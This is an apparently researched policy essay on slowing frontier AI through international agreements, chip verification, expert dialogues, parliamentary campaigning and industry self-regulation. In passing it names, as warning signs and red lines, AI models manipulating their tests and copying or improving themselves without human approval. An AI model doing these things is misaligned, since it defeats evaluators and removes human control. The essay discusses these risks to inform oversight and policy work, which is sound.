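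Gan wrote the model to test Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development. Axios' *First look* (2026) says the plan aims to delay superintelligence until 2040. Under the plan, the United States and China would pause from 2035 to 2040, about twice as long as the pause that even the cheaper monitoring could support in Gan's example.

The dates depend on assumptions that nobody can check yet, including how much each government values its lead. Gan also treats monitoring only as an expense. Governments may worry more that inspectors will learn their secrets, and the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman consider this the main reason arms control is rare. The general finding is more convincing than the dates. If chips keep accumulating, an agreement that is safe in its first year can become dangerous in its third, even if everyone has complied.

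### Warning signs and brakes

Wagman thinks governments should negotiate about when to slow down, since they are unlikely to agree on how fast AI should develop. They would agree in advance on signs that a dangerous capability was approaching. Possible signs include AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, models making more sophisticated attempts to manipulate their tests, and unusual jumps in the use of computing power. When a sign appeared, developers would have to slow or stop specified work before anyone reached the capability.

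This asks less of governments than a permanent speed limit, because each can hope never to need the brakes. But most of the signs would appear first inside a company, where a rival government cannot easily look, and Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. The aim is to make cheating detectable, with consequences serious enough that complying becomes the better choice. In the game, this means raising S and lowering T.

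Nuclear arms control is the usual model for an AI agreement between governments that do not trust each other. In *The Pope and Anthropic agree*, Wagman (2026) prefers finance as a model, because private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure worldwide, whereas states developed nuclear weapons at identifiable sites. Wagman used to chair a risk group at the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism.

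The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) began in 1989 with a short paragraph in a Group of Seven summit declaration, so no legislature had to ratify it. Its assessors judge whether a country's laws and regulators stop financial crime, but they don't inspect banks themselves. The FATF puts countries that fail on a grey list or, in the worst cases, a blacklist. Members must then apply extra scrutiny to transactions with blacklisted countries. A bank that fails to do this risks heavy fines and the loss of its access to dollars, so many banks stop doing business in those countries. Membership has grown from 16 to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have promised to apply the FATF's standards.

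Trager (2026) proposed in *Foreign Affairs* in December that his standards body for AI be built on this model. He sees little hope at present of a binding treaty on the pace of AI, but thinks governments could set up the body within months through a summit declaration. Its standards might forbid the release of models that pose serious biological risks and require outside safety evaluations. They might also require strict supervision, and a way to stop the process, when AI develops its own successors.

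Anyone can check whether a country has adopted such standards by reading its laws. To find out whether companies obey them, the body would collect data from firms that supply computing power and from leading developers. Members could refuse to buy AI services from badly regulated countries or to sell them what they need to build their own. The Netherlands could withhold the machines that print advanced chips, Germany the optics and South Korea the memory. Trager expects Washington and Beijing would probably join, especially if their trading partners did.

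His plan needs neither 67 Senate votes nor foreign inspectors, so it avoids two of the hardest obstacles that distrust creates. It is weaker against secret cheating, because a government can pass an excellent law and quietly exempt a military laboratory. The data would also come from companies that the same government can instruct.

The FATF has also had more success with small countries than with powerful ones. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023 over the invasion of Ukraine but did not blacklist Russia, despite Ukraine's repeated requests. An AI body would face the same temptation to spare the United States and China, the two countries whose compliance matters most.

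### What inspectors could and could not check

A limit on computing power is easier to verify than most rules on AI because so few factories make advanced chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides verification into three tasks. Inspectors would have to track new chips from the factory, make sure nobody uses supervised chips for forbidden work, and find existing chips that a country has not declared.

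They judge the first two tasks feasible with today's supply chain, if only because governments could halt chip production or cut the power to a supervised data centre as a last resort. Finding undeclared chips is harder. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre with the equivalent of about 10,000 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips, because it needs conspicuous cooling equipment. Much smaller sites look like ordinary commercial buildings. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would trace most of the rest but leave about a million unaccounted for.

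Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a government actively hiding a site could keep one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips undetected. The 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. Koopmanschap and Barten do not address how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement or what would happen after someone found a violation, both of which a treaty would have to settle.

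For data centres that inspectors know about, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent sources of evidence:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that monitor data passing between chips
- sensors that measure signs of activity such as power use
- whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence agencies

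Baker and colleagues proposed six sources so that inspectors would still have evidence if one failed. The sources that rely on people are almost ready to use, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government determined to cheat. Those that rely on hardware could eventually be far more precise, but Baker and colleagues say that a cheat could probably get around them until engineers solve many problems, such as proving that a chip matches its published design.

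Rules on research would be harder to check than rules on chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that about half of the new methods behind two leading models took fewer than eight H100s' worth of computing capacity to develop. Scher knows of no way to find every group of chips that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers trying to advance frontier AI would usually need enough chips to make detection more likely.

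#### How small a violation matters

Whether these gaps would make an agreement unworkable depends on the limit that governments choose. The draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues is among the strictest proposals. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce it, and monitoring would extend to groups of as few as 16 H100 chips, several hundred times smaller than the data centres that satellites reliably find.

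More than two dozen researchers who proposed a "hardwired pause" in October 2026 worry mainly about much larger violations. Under their plan, factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones. William Fithian, one of the researchers, told Nautilus that OpenAI probably needed more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra. A country could hardly do that while pretending to use the chips for something else. He said this leeway was good news because the verification tools were still in development.

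The hardwired pause would also partly solve the problem Gan identified. In Gan's model, the time to respond shrinks because computing power keeps growing, and halting production of training chips would remove most of that growth. Better training methods would still weaken the limit by letting developers do more with the chips they had. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of the group say a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

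Current proposals for verifying compliance would probably catch a very large violation but probably miss a small one. That is enough for an agreement that limits only the biggest training runs, as long as small projects cannot produce the most dangerous systems, and nobody knows how long that will remain true.

### Where public distrust returns

Instruments can reduce the need for trust between governments, but a government that receives an inspector's report still has to persuade its own public to accept it. In November 2002, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to readmit weapons inspectors. In March 2003, Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, reported that his team had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. Nine days later, Vice President Dick Cheney said on television that he thought ElBaradei was wrong. The United States invaded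 that week with the support of most Americans. The team it later sent to search Iraq found no stockpiles of banned weapons.

The Iraq case does not fit the argument from distrust well, because the inspectors were right and many Americans disregarded them out of trust in their own leaders. The harm from distrust came later. In August 2013, after a chemical attack near Damascus, the British government asked the House of Commons to support military action in principle and lost by 285 votes to 272. Prime Minister David Cameron told the House that the Iraq episode had poisoned public opinion. The false accusation against Iraq had made it harder to punish a real violation ten years later.

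An accusation about AI would be at least as hard for the public to judge. The evidence might be a pattern of electricity use or a report from a spy, and officials would want to keep some of it secret. In the United States, supporters of the party out of power would tend to doubt whatever the president said about it. The Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* already calls a pacing agreement with China "unverifiable by its nature", though satellites can see China's largest data centres. A president would have a better chance of convincing doubters with several independent sources of evidence, some open to outside experts, than with a single secret one.

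Inspection also needs the consent of the people it affects. Scher's 28 possible methods include monitoring software on researchers' work computers, lie detectors and international search warrants, and he says some may prove undesirable. He estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers would be affected, so most voters would never meet an inspector. Voters might still object on principle, and AI companies would have good reason to encourage their objections.

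The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how a legislature can approve inspections and then limit them. Under the convention, any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, and that state may not refuse. But when Congress passed a law in 1998 to implement the convention, it allowed the president to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. No country has ever demanded such an inspection, so nobody knows what would happen if a president refused.

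Public distrust could matter most when a government has to penalize a violation. A country that bans chip exports loses sales and jobs. Hetherington's theory predicts that distrustful people will resist such a sacrifice, although Devine's experiments suggest that the effect may be small. It is much easier to win support for restarting one's own AI development, because voters give up nothing and the industry welcomes it, but doing so ends the agreement. A government that cannot threaten a milder penalty may prefer to ignore small violations, and the other side may come to expect that.

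### Slowing down without China

The United States would need much less of this machinery if it could slow down alone and stay ahead. An article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, argues that it probably could. Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average, measured by public release date. The article's main claim is that China keeps up partly by following closely behind. Chinese developers train on the answers of American models (distillation), learn which methods work, and buy specialised data after the price has fallen.

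The Institute for Progress, a Washington research organisation, estimates that distillation reduces China's lag by about six and a half months. Leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which on past trends should put them roughly 13 months ahead. Without American models to follow, China would therefore be 13 or 14 months behind.

If American companies kept developing models but held each one back for an extra six months of safety tests, Chinese developers would also wait six months longer for models to learn from, so the gap between the two countries might hardly change. Restrictions on computing power, or on the use of AI to automate AI research, would reduce the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. Each advance takes several times as much computing power as the one before, so a company that gave up a large share of its chips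 would fall behind by less than one might expect.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* similarly concludes that ordinary safety rules would affect the race too little to matter.

The ChinaTalk estimates assume that Chinese companies remain short of chips and do not find better methods faster than their richer American rivals. The article acknowledges that the evidence for its distillation figure is scarce. China seems to be closest to the United States in AI that writes software, the skill most useful for automating AI research. Lee cites Stanford University's AI Index, which put the American lead at only 2.7 percent in March 2026. That figure compares the performance of the best models rather than their release dates, so it is compatible with a lag of several months, but it suggests that the lead would be easy to lose.

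Gan's model supports part of the case. A follower that depends on the leader's discoveries slows down as it draws level, so it needs 12 months to make up a six-month gap. Even on these favourable assumptions, the United States could halt completely on its own for about a year without losing its lead, compared with the ten years of the hardwired pause. Gan also finds that some domestic safety rules make a catastrophe somewhere in the world more likely if the follower keeps racing. These rules delay the leader late in development, when the follower can catch up and build very capable systems with less safety research behind them.

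The United States could slow down for that long without a treaty vote, an international agency or trust in China. It would still need public support and a law or policy that survived the next election. In the assurance game, a secure lead raises S for the United States, and if S were as high as P, slowing down would be at least as good for it as continuing, whatever China did. The lead doesn't raise S for China, which would still need confidence that the United States had slowed down.

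Wesley Holliday, another of the researchers behind the hardwired pause, told Nautilus that a temporary American pause might interest China in joining. In his work on the Cold War, Kydd argues that Mikhail Gorbachev won Western trust by making concessions that an aggressive Soviet leader would not have made, such as withdrawing troops from eastern Europe. By that reasoning, an American slowdown designed to preserve the entire US lead would give Beijing little reason to see it as a concession, though it would be easier to defend at home.

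## What researchers and campaigners can do that governments do not

A government that will not negotiate about slowing AI may still let its scientists meet scientists from a rival country. Those scientists can agree on what the danger is, and sometimes on a remedy, years before diplomats take up the subject. Political scientists call such a group an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who share knowledge and policy aims and whose advice shapes what states do.

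Haas's (1992) introduction to a special issue of *International Organization* describes how this influence works. When officials face a technical problem, such as a thinning ozone layer, and cannot tell which policy would serve their country, they ask specialists. If the specialists agree about causes and effects, their account shapes what officials think the national interest is. The specialists may also propose policies and terms that negotiators could agree on. Some then take jobs in ministries and agencies, where their ideas can outlast the minister who hired them. If the same network of specialists has advised several governments, the negotiators start with a similar understanding of the problem.

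In this account, officials have to trust the experts, but they can act on the experts' advice without public trust, at least until an agreement needs votes or money. Expert networks are therefore an obvious thing to try in a country where political trust is low.

Haas also distinguishes these experts from lobbyists. Experts should withdraw their advice if the evidence contradicts their theory, while lobbyists keep their demand and look for another argument. Cross (2013) complains in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* that most later research focused narrowly on scientists and single cases. Researchers tend to pick cases in which experts had influence, so nobody knows how often governments ignore experts who agree with each other.

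### From Pugwash to the ABM Treaty

Twenty-two scientists from ten countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash in July 1957 to discuss nuclear weapons. This and later Pugwash conferences became the best-known example of track-two dialogue, in which experts from rival states talk unofficially and often report back to their governments.

One of their main subjects was missile defence. In the early 1960s many officials on both sides thought interceptors were harmless because they only destroy incoming weapons. A group of American physicists and strategists disagreed. If a rival's interceptors would stop half of all incoming missiles, a country that wants 200 to get through has to build 400. A country with good defences might also strike first in a crisis, hoping to shoot down the few missiles its rival had left. On this reasoning, both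 countries would be safer if neither had missile defences.

Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, traces the idea from these American experts to the 1972 treaty. Matthew Evangelista's book *Unarmed Forces* (1999) follows it into the Soviet Union. The main steps were:

1. In 1964, at a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, the physicist Murray Gell-Mann and Jack Ruina, a former head of the Pentagon's research agency, presented the case against missile defences. The Soviet scientists were sceptical.
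2. A smaller Soviet-American group kept discussing the subject over the next few years. The chemist Paul Doty led the Americans, and Mikhail Millionshchikov of the Soviet Academy of Sciences led the Soviet members, who had contacts in government.
3. In June 1967 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, put the argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in New Jersey. Kosygin rejected it angrily because he thought defence was moral and attack was not.
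4. In July 1968 the two governments announced that they would discuss limits on both offensive and defensive missiles.
5. Talks opened in November 1969. The treaty of May 1972 allowed each country two defended sites with 100 interceptors at each.

Governments had to act at every stage after the second. McNamara accepted the experts' argument, but political pressure led him to announce in September 1967 that the United States would build a limited system. Scientists testified against its successor and people who lived near the planned sites protested, but the Senate voted to continue the programme in August 1969, when the vice president broke a tie. Only the two governments could give up their interceptors, and only they had satellites to check that the other had done so.

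The Soviet government also had selfish reasons to agree, since its engineers were struggling with a defence system around Moscow while American technology improved. But in 1967 Kosygin had not thought a limit on defences was worth bargaining for at all. The scientists had spent years explaining why it might be, and they probably deserve some credit for the Soviet government's later willingness to consider one.

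Adler found that the American experts were divided into several factions that shared some common ground against their opponents. AI safety researchers are also divided, over how likely a catastrophe is and whether to ask for slower development or a ban. The missile experts' success suggests that AI researchers do not have to settle every such dispute to succeed.

Evangelista found that Soviet scientists had trouble reaching their leaders, but a leader they convinced could change policy quickly. American scientists could reach officials easily, but Congress, the Pentagon or a later president could block or reverse what they achieved. The same difference applies to AI, so a few well-connected scientists in Beijing might have more effect than hundreds in Washington.

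Contacts between experts can also dwindle when relations between governments worsen. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers* examines cooperation between American and Russian nuclear scientists in the 1990s. Many of the programmes showed promise but then faltered, which people have often blamed on high-level politics and changing national interests.

### Scientific reports and dialogues on AI

The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing to a shared body of expert findings on AI. Governments agreed at Bletchley to create it, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. About 100 experts contributed to the first full edition, which appeared in January 2025. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, nominated members of its advisory panel, as did the UN, the European Union and the OECD. The report summarizes what general-purpose AI can do, what could go wrong and how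 well safeguards work, but makes no policy recommendations. It also describes where the contributors disagreed, for instance about how likely humans are to lose control of AI.

The report gave governments a common reference, but it did not commit any of them to a policy. Bengio confirmed to *TIME* that the US government declined to back the second edition, published in February 2026. Governments can thus withdraw their support from an expert body without disputing its findings.

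The International Dialogues on AI Safety resemble Pugwash more closely. Western participants have included Bengio and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Chinese participants have included Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. Scientists began the series in Britain in October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024 they agreed on red lines that no AI system should cross, among them helping people build weapons of mass destruction and copying or improving itself without explicit human approval. In Venice that September they called for emergency preparedness agreements between states, and in Shanghai in July 2025 they called for red lines that governments could verify.

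No government had to do anything as a result. In Shenzhen in November 2026, Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control. The scientists had done so in Shanghai, but so had many other people by then. Yao and Fu have the kind of access that Evangelista considered decisive in Moscow. Showing that they changed Chinese policy would require evidence from inside the government, and Cold War historians obtained that kind of evidence only decades later.

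The Singapore Consensus sets research priorities in three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after release. More than 100 people from 11 countries agreed on these priorities at a conference in April 2025. They came from universities, government institutes and companies, including leading developers in the United States and China. Rivals can cooperate on some of this research without giving away an advantage, since a better way to measure whether a model is dangerous does not make anyone's model more powerful. Singapore's government hosted the conference and promoted its results, but the consensus does not commit any state to funding the research.

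#### A letter to the British prime minister

The United Kingdom provides the clearest recent case of a government acting on expert advice about AI. In late November 2026 its AI Security Institute, a state body that tests frontier models, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports the passages he read to MPs on 30 November. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

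Burnham called for international agreement that people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers should report risks and incidents, that independent experts should check how companies manage those risks, and that governments should keep AI out of the hands of bad actors. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he also set up a cabinet committee on AI and offered the institute's expertise to other countries. He wants members of the Group of 20, which Britain chairs in 2027, to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The institute was to publish proposed standards before the Miami summit.

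This followed the sequence Haas describes, from uncertainty to advice to policy, and it took days. But the institute belongs to the government it advised, and it gave its warning at a receptive moment, just after a cyberattack that Burnham described as AI-enabled had disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions. Britain also needs other governments to agree. The Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts Burnham with Trump, who wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. The institute's American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's funding.

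The two institutes still have a way to communicate. In a September answer included in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister confirmed that Britain chairs the international network of AI testing bodies, whose members include the United States and the European Union. The minister had been asked about talks on regulating superintelligence but mentioned no negotiations.

### Taking the case to lawmakers

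Campaigners try to reach lawmakers and often the public. They began with open letters. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, but no leading company paused. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and its signatories included chief executives of AI companies.

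A third letter, in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* lists five Nobel laureates among the signatories. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, notes that they range politically from Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Such letters make it harder to dismiss the concern as eccentric or partisan, but legislators can praise them without acting.

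Miotti's organisation, ControlAI, therefore asks lawmakers one at a time to take a public position. It began in Britain in late 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. García Martínez describes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* how she and her colleagues sent cold emails, explained the risk in person and asked each politician to sign a statement supporting binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. Staffers and MPs warned them that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". The first ten or so signatures were the hardest to get. After 40 or 50, supporters started introducing their colleagues to ControlAI, and the campaign spread more easily.

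*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza, reports that 125 politicians had signed in support of ControlAI's campaign by May 2026, 93 of them at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About three staff members had held more than 160 meetings, and almost half of the politicians they met who had not already backed the campaign went on to sign.

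lgonza compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and ranks it among the fastest, at about 94 politicians a year. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on EU membership, won over 87 in a year. But all 87 were members of the House of Commons. ControlAI's Westminster supporters were split almost evenly between the two houses, which implies about 35 MPs a year. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, recruited MPs at the same rate. ControlAI's result is still good for a small team with an unfamiliar cause, though not exceptional by this measure. lgonza discloses that the assessment's writers belong to a group that works with ControlAI.

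#### From signatures to bills

Some supporters did more than sign. In March 2026 a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment that would let ministers order the shutdown of a data centre or AI model in an emergency. The government later rejected the idea of a kill switch. On 8 September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prohibit superintelligence, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Burnham to support it. The government refused, according to Stan (2026) in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

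Bills of this kind rarely become law and mostly serve to put pressure on ministers, as Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* explains. The pressure continued on 19 November, when the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake led a debate on regulating advanced AI, which *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) describes as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber. Burnham called for an international agreement 11 days later. Campaigners had asked for Britain to use its G20 presidency to get one. However, the prime minister cited the institute's letter and did not adopt the ban.

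In the United States, ControlAI's staff had briefed 18 members of Congress and aides in more than 90 offices by May 2026. That September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills to ban superintelligence and to pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Both went to committee, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders plans to revive the legislation in January 2027, when the new Congress meets.

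### Speaking bluntly or quietly

Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's plan, thinks most of the safety community has neglected the simplest task, which is telling politicians about the risk of extinction from AI. In *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* (2026), he argues that most politicians have never heard of this risk or of superintelligence, but need little persuading once someone tells them, because they want to stay alive. In his view, the difficulty is getting their attention and then giving them something specific to do. He says people who fear extinction keep finding reasons to do other work, such as testing models, working on safety inside an AI company, or writing policy papers that leave extinction out. He attributes this partly to a wish not to alienate friends in the industry.

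*The current bottleneck is political will* (2026), by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, describes a joint submission to an international consultation that did not name a single risk. About ten civil society groups drafted it, and most of them had publicly called for red lines on AI. They feared that officials who disagreed about one danger would stop reading. CeSIA declined to sign. Its head estimates that at least a third of the policymakers he has met at international forums lack even a basic awareness of the problem. He also admits that CeSIA once removed the risks page from its own website.

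Readers of Alfour's article questioned his evidence. One counted only 35 MPs, out of 650 in the Commons, among the 112 politicians who had signed by then, and noted that 33 had signed a separate motion on AI. This reader looked up five signatories and found statements about superintelligence only from Lake. Another reader argued that politicians might take an easy step, such as signing a vague statement, after one briefing, but would need real conviction to pass a law that stops companies making a great deal of money. ControlAI's experience so far fits that argument, since it has won signatures, debates and bills but no law.

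The case for quieter work is that an official can adopt a useful measure without believing that AI could cause human extinction. A minister worried about cyberattacks may fund a testing institute that can later detect other dangers. Loud warnings can also backfire. The CeSIA article cites the researcher Richard Ngo's argument that raising the alarm without a concrete proposal can push people into racing to build AI, and gives the founding of OpenAI as an example. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues separately against opening with the most extreme outcome, and discusses whether intermittent political pressure can last long enough to produce effective safeguards.

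Mild wording also has a drawback, because a politician who reads only the mildest documents could reasonably conclude that experts are not very worried. When Bengio announced an update to the International AI Safety Report in October 2025, Connor Leahy, now ControlAI's US director, complained that it left out superintelligence and existential risk. His criticism applies better to the update than to the whole project, since the main report of that January had discussed loss of control.

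In practice the two approaches support each other. Lake's speech relied on experiments by Apollo Research, one of the testing organisations that Alfour considers a distraction. Burnham's letter came from another testing body, but by then campaigners had spent two years making Parliament familiar with the subject.

### Distrust among the people raising the alarm

Many safety researchers themselves have little faith in governments. In *Intergenerational trauma impeding cooperative existential safety efforts* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch traces this to the years when mainstream institutions ignored or mocked them. Of the about 100 people he knew who had been through this, at least 30 had concluded that institutions were ignorant and untrustworthy. Critch thinks this attitude keeps them from working with newcomers who could help, and leaves small groups hostile to the rest of the world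 and to one another.

Critch's main objection to people who expect nothing from outsiders is that they treat a past reaction as a permanent trait. An official who dismissed the danger when AI could barely write a paragraph might react differently to a system that writes software. Critch also suggested that such people will favour more drastic plans. Some in the community had hoped that one group would build a powerful AI first and use it to stop everyone else, a plan that seems necessary only if governments are useless.

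John Wentworth, who does technical research on aligning AI with human aims, doubted that governments would act even if a company showed them something frightening. He asked why they would jointly prevent dangerous AI when they had not banned gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more infectious or deadly. Others cited the handling of Covid-19 as a reason for doubt. One of Critch's readers drew the opposite lesson from the pandemic, because they had found it easier than expected to get governments to listen and act slightly more sensibly.

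Later events partly support both views. In 2025 the Trump administration restricted federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, but no international ban followed. In 2026 AI agents broke into real companies, a very clear demonstration of the kind Critch had in mind. Governments responded with talks, a crisis channel and proposals for standards, but none of these stopped frontier development.

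Pessimism can also be self-fulfilling. If experts rarely ask governments to act, they cannot learn much about governments from the lack of a response. The CeSIA article estimates that about 500 people in some 45 organisations work on AI safety governance, and that American groups employ 3.6 researchers for every advocate. By comparison, the UN climate convention had admitted 3,907 non-governmental organisations as observers by 2025. *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance* reports that safety researchers were very surprised that an early round of 60 meetings with British politicians had produced 20 signatures.

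Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, argues that the AI safety community has misunderstood the problem by treating safety as a technical puzzle. Nuclear weapons reliably do what their owners want, but nuclear war remains a danger because of how states behave. A perfectly obedient AI would likewise be dangerous if reckless people controlled it. Casper wants the community to focus on building government capacity, making companies accountable and preparing for disasters.

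Steven Byrnes, who works on technical alignment, replied that both kinds of work are necessary, because someone has to invent a secure laboratory before regulators can require scientists to use one. He also pointed out that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had already moved from technical research to governance. They disagree partly because Casper thinks today's methods can probably control much more capable systems, while Byrnes thinks the problem will become much harder. Either way, someone has to make companies use the methods, and safety researchers who distrust governments have not found another institution that could do it everywhere.

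### Whether the public trusts the experts

People trust scientists far more than politicians. In October 2024 the Pew Research Center found that 76 percent of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's interest, down from 87 percent in April 2020. Confidence was higher among Democrats (88 percent) than Republicans (66 percent). A survey of almost 72,000 people in 68 countries, which Viktoria Cologna, Niels Mede and colleagues published in 2025, found that trust in scientists averaged 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5. Only 52 percent of respondents thought scientists should be more involved in making policy.

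These figures may overstate trust in AI researchers. People asked about "scientists" probably think of doctors or physicists, few of whom build what they warn about. Annenberg surveys published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025 found that Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, largely because of worries about unintended consequences. Views of AI scientists were also less divided by party, which could help an expert trying to reach US senators from both parties.

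The more damaging charge is that safety groups serve the companies. Casper notes that if the danger lies in badly aligned machines, the firms that promise to align them look like the solution, and they stand to gain trillions of dollars and enormous power. Alfour's complaint about friendships and jobs in the industry raises the same suspicion. The head of CeSIA encountered it among government officials, who asked him after Anthropic announced its Mythos model whether the danger was just hype. He had to explain that a company can be good at marketing and still be describing a real trend.

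The charge fits some groups better than others. A testing organisation that needs a company's permission to examine its models has a reason to stay on good terms with it. ControlAI is asking Parliament to outlaw what the leading companies are trying to build, so it is unlikely to be doing them a favour. But its statement opens by citing the chief executives of AI companies, along with scientists and Nobel laureates. Campaigners use the executives' fears as evidence, so anyone who thinks those fears are marketing will doubt the campaigners too.

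Fear of AI can also spread faster than the organisations that might channel it. Transformer discusses a violent attack that some opponents of AI celebrated and safety groups condemned. It suggests such episodes may follow when a technical community warns of danger before building a broad coalition to turn people's anger into political action.

### What still needs a government

Experts and campaigners can supply knowledge, contacts between rivals and draft proposals. Occasionally, private scientists can even begin inspections. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, reached an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences and set up seismometers near the Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan. The US government had long doubted that Moscow would allow foreign monitors so close. The project showed that Moscow might, and gave supporters of a test ban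 a working example. But the scientists needed Soviet permission to be there, and when Soviet testing resumed in 1987, they had to switch their instruments off during the explosions.

AI researchers could run a similar demonstration by testing monitoring devices in a data centre whose owner agreed, perhaps with Chinese and American engineers working side by side. The test would answer practical questions about cost and secrecy before diplomats needed the answers. It would not give inspectors a right to enter a data centre whose owner refused, and a country planning to cheat would be the most likely to refuse.

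Researchers and campaigners can do less about laws and penalties. ControlAI could write a bill, but only Parliament can pass it, and only a government can fine a company or stop a shipment of chips. Experts who find a violation can publish it and hope that customers, investors or voters react, but they may have nothing to publish if a state hides its largest project in a military laboratory.

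## Voluntary restraint by AI companies

An AI company can slow its own work without a treaty, a vote or foreign inspectors, so voluntary restraint seems to avoid the problems that public distrust creates for international agreements. But a company that holds back alone may lose customers and staff to rivals that do not. Most proposals therefore depend on several companies holding back together, each believing that the others will.

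### When an industry can police itself

Private rules work best when few companies have to follow them. Suppose each company in a pact has a 90 percent chance of keeping its word, whatever the others do. The chance that all of them keep it is 81 percent with two companies, 53 percent with six and 12 percent with 20. The companies must also be able to see one another's conduct so that they can object to breaches. One company's failure must hurt the rest, which gives them a reason to interfere in a rival's business. Finally, leaving the pact or cheating must do a company more harm than good.

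The American nuclear power industry came close to meeting all four conditions after the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979. Plant operators feared that another accident anywhere could end the industry, and within the year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute sends experienced engineers to inspect and grade every plant, and its president presents the grades to a closed meeting of the companies' chief executives. Poor grades can also raise a plant's insurance premiums. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees describes how executives pressed the worst performers to improve.

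Rees also credits the government regulator, which could close a plant. In 1987 it closed Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, where operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute had criticised the plant for years with little effect, but after the closure its criticism helped force out the owner's top executives. The most successful example of self-regulation was therefore backed by a government regulator.

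The chemical industry tried something similar with less success. After a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the American chemical makers' association required its members to adopt a safety and environmental code called Responsible Care. Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members' plants with those of other companies in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), and found that the members reduced their pollution more slowly. They attributed this to the lack of penalties for ignoring the code, which meant a heavy polluter could join, enjoy the better reputation and change nothing. The association later began to require outside certification.

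Frontier AI meets the first condition fairly well. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto argues that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that others will struggle to catch up. The other conditions are harder to meet. Companies train and test their models in private. An accident at one company might lead to regulation of all of them, but it might also send customers to a rival. No private body can fine a developer or deny it anything it needs.

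### Promises made before the summer of 2026

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They promised, among other things, to test models before release, share information about risks and protect their model weights from theft. Nine more companies joined over the following year.

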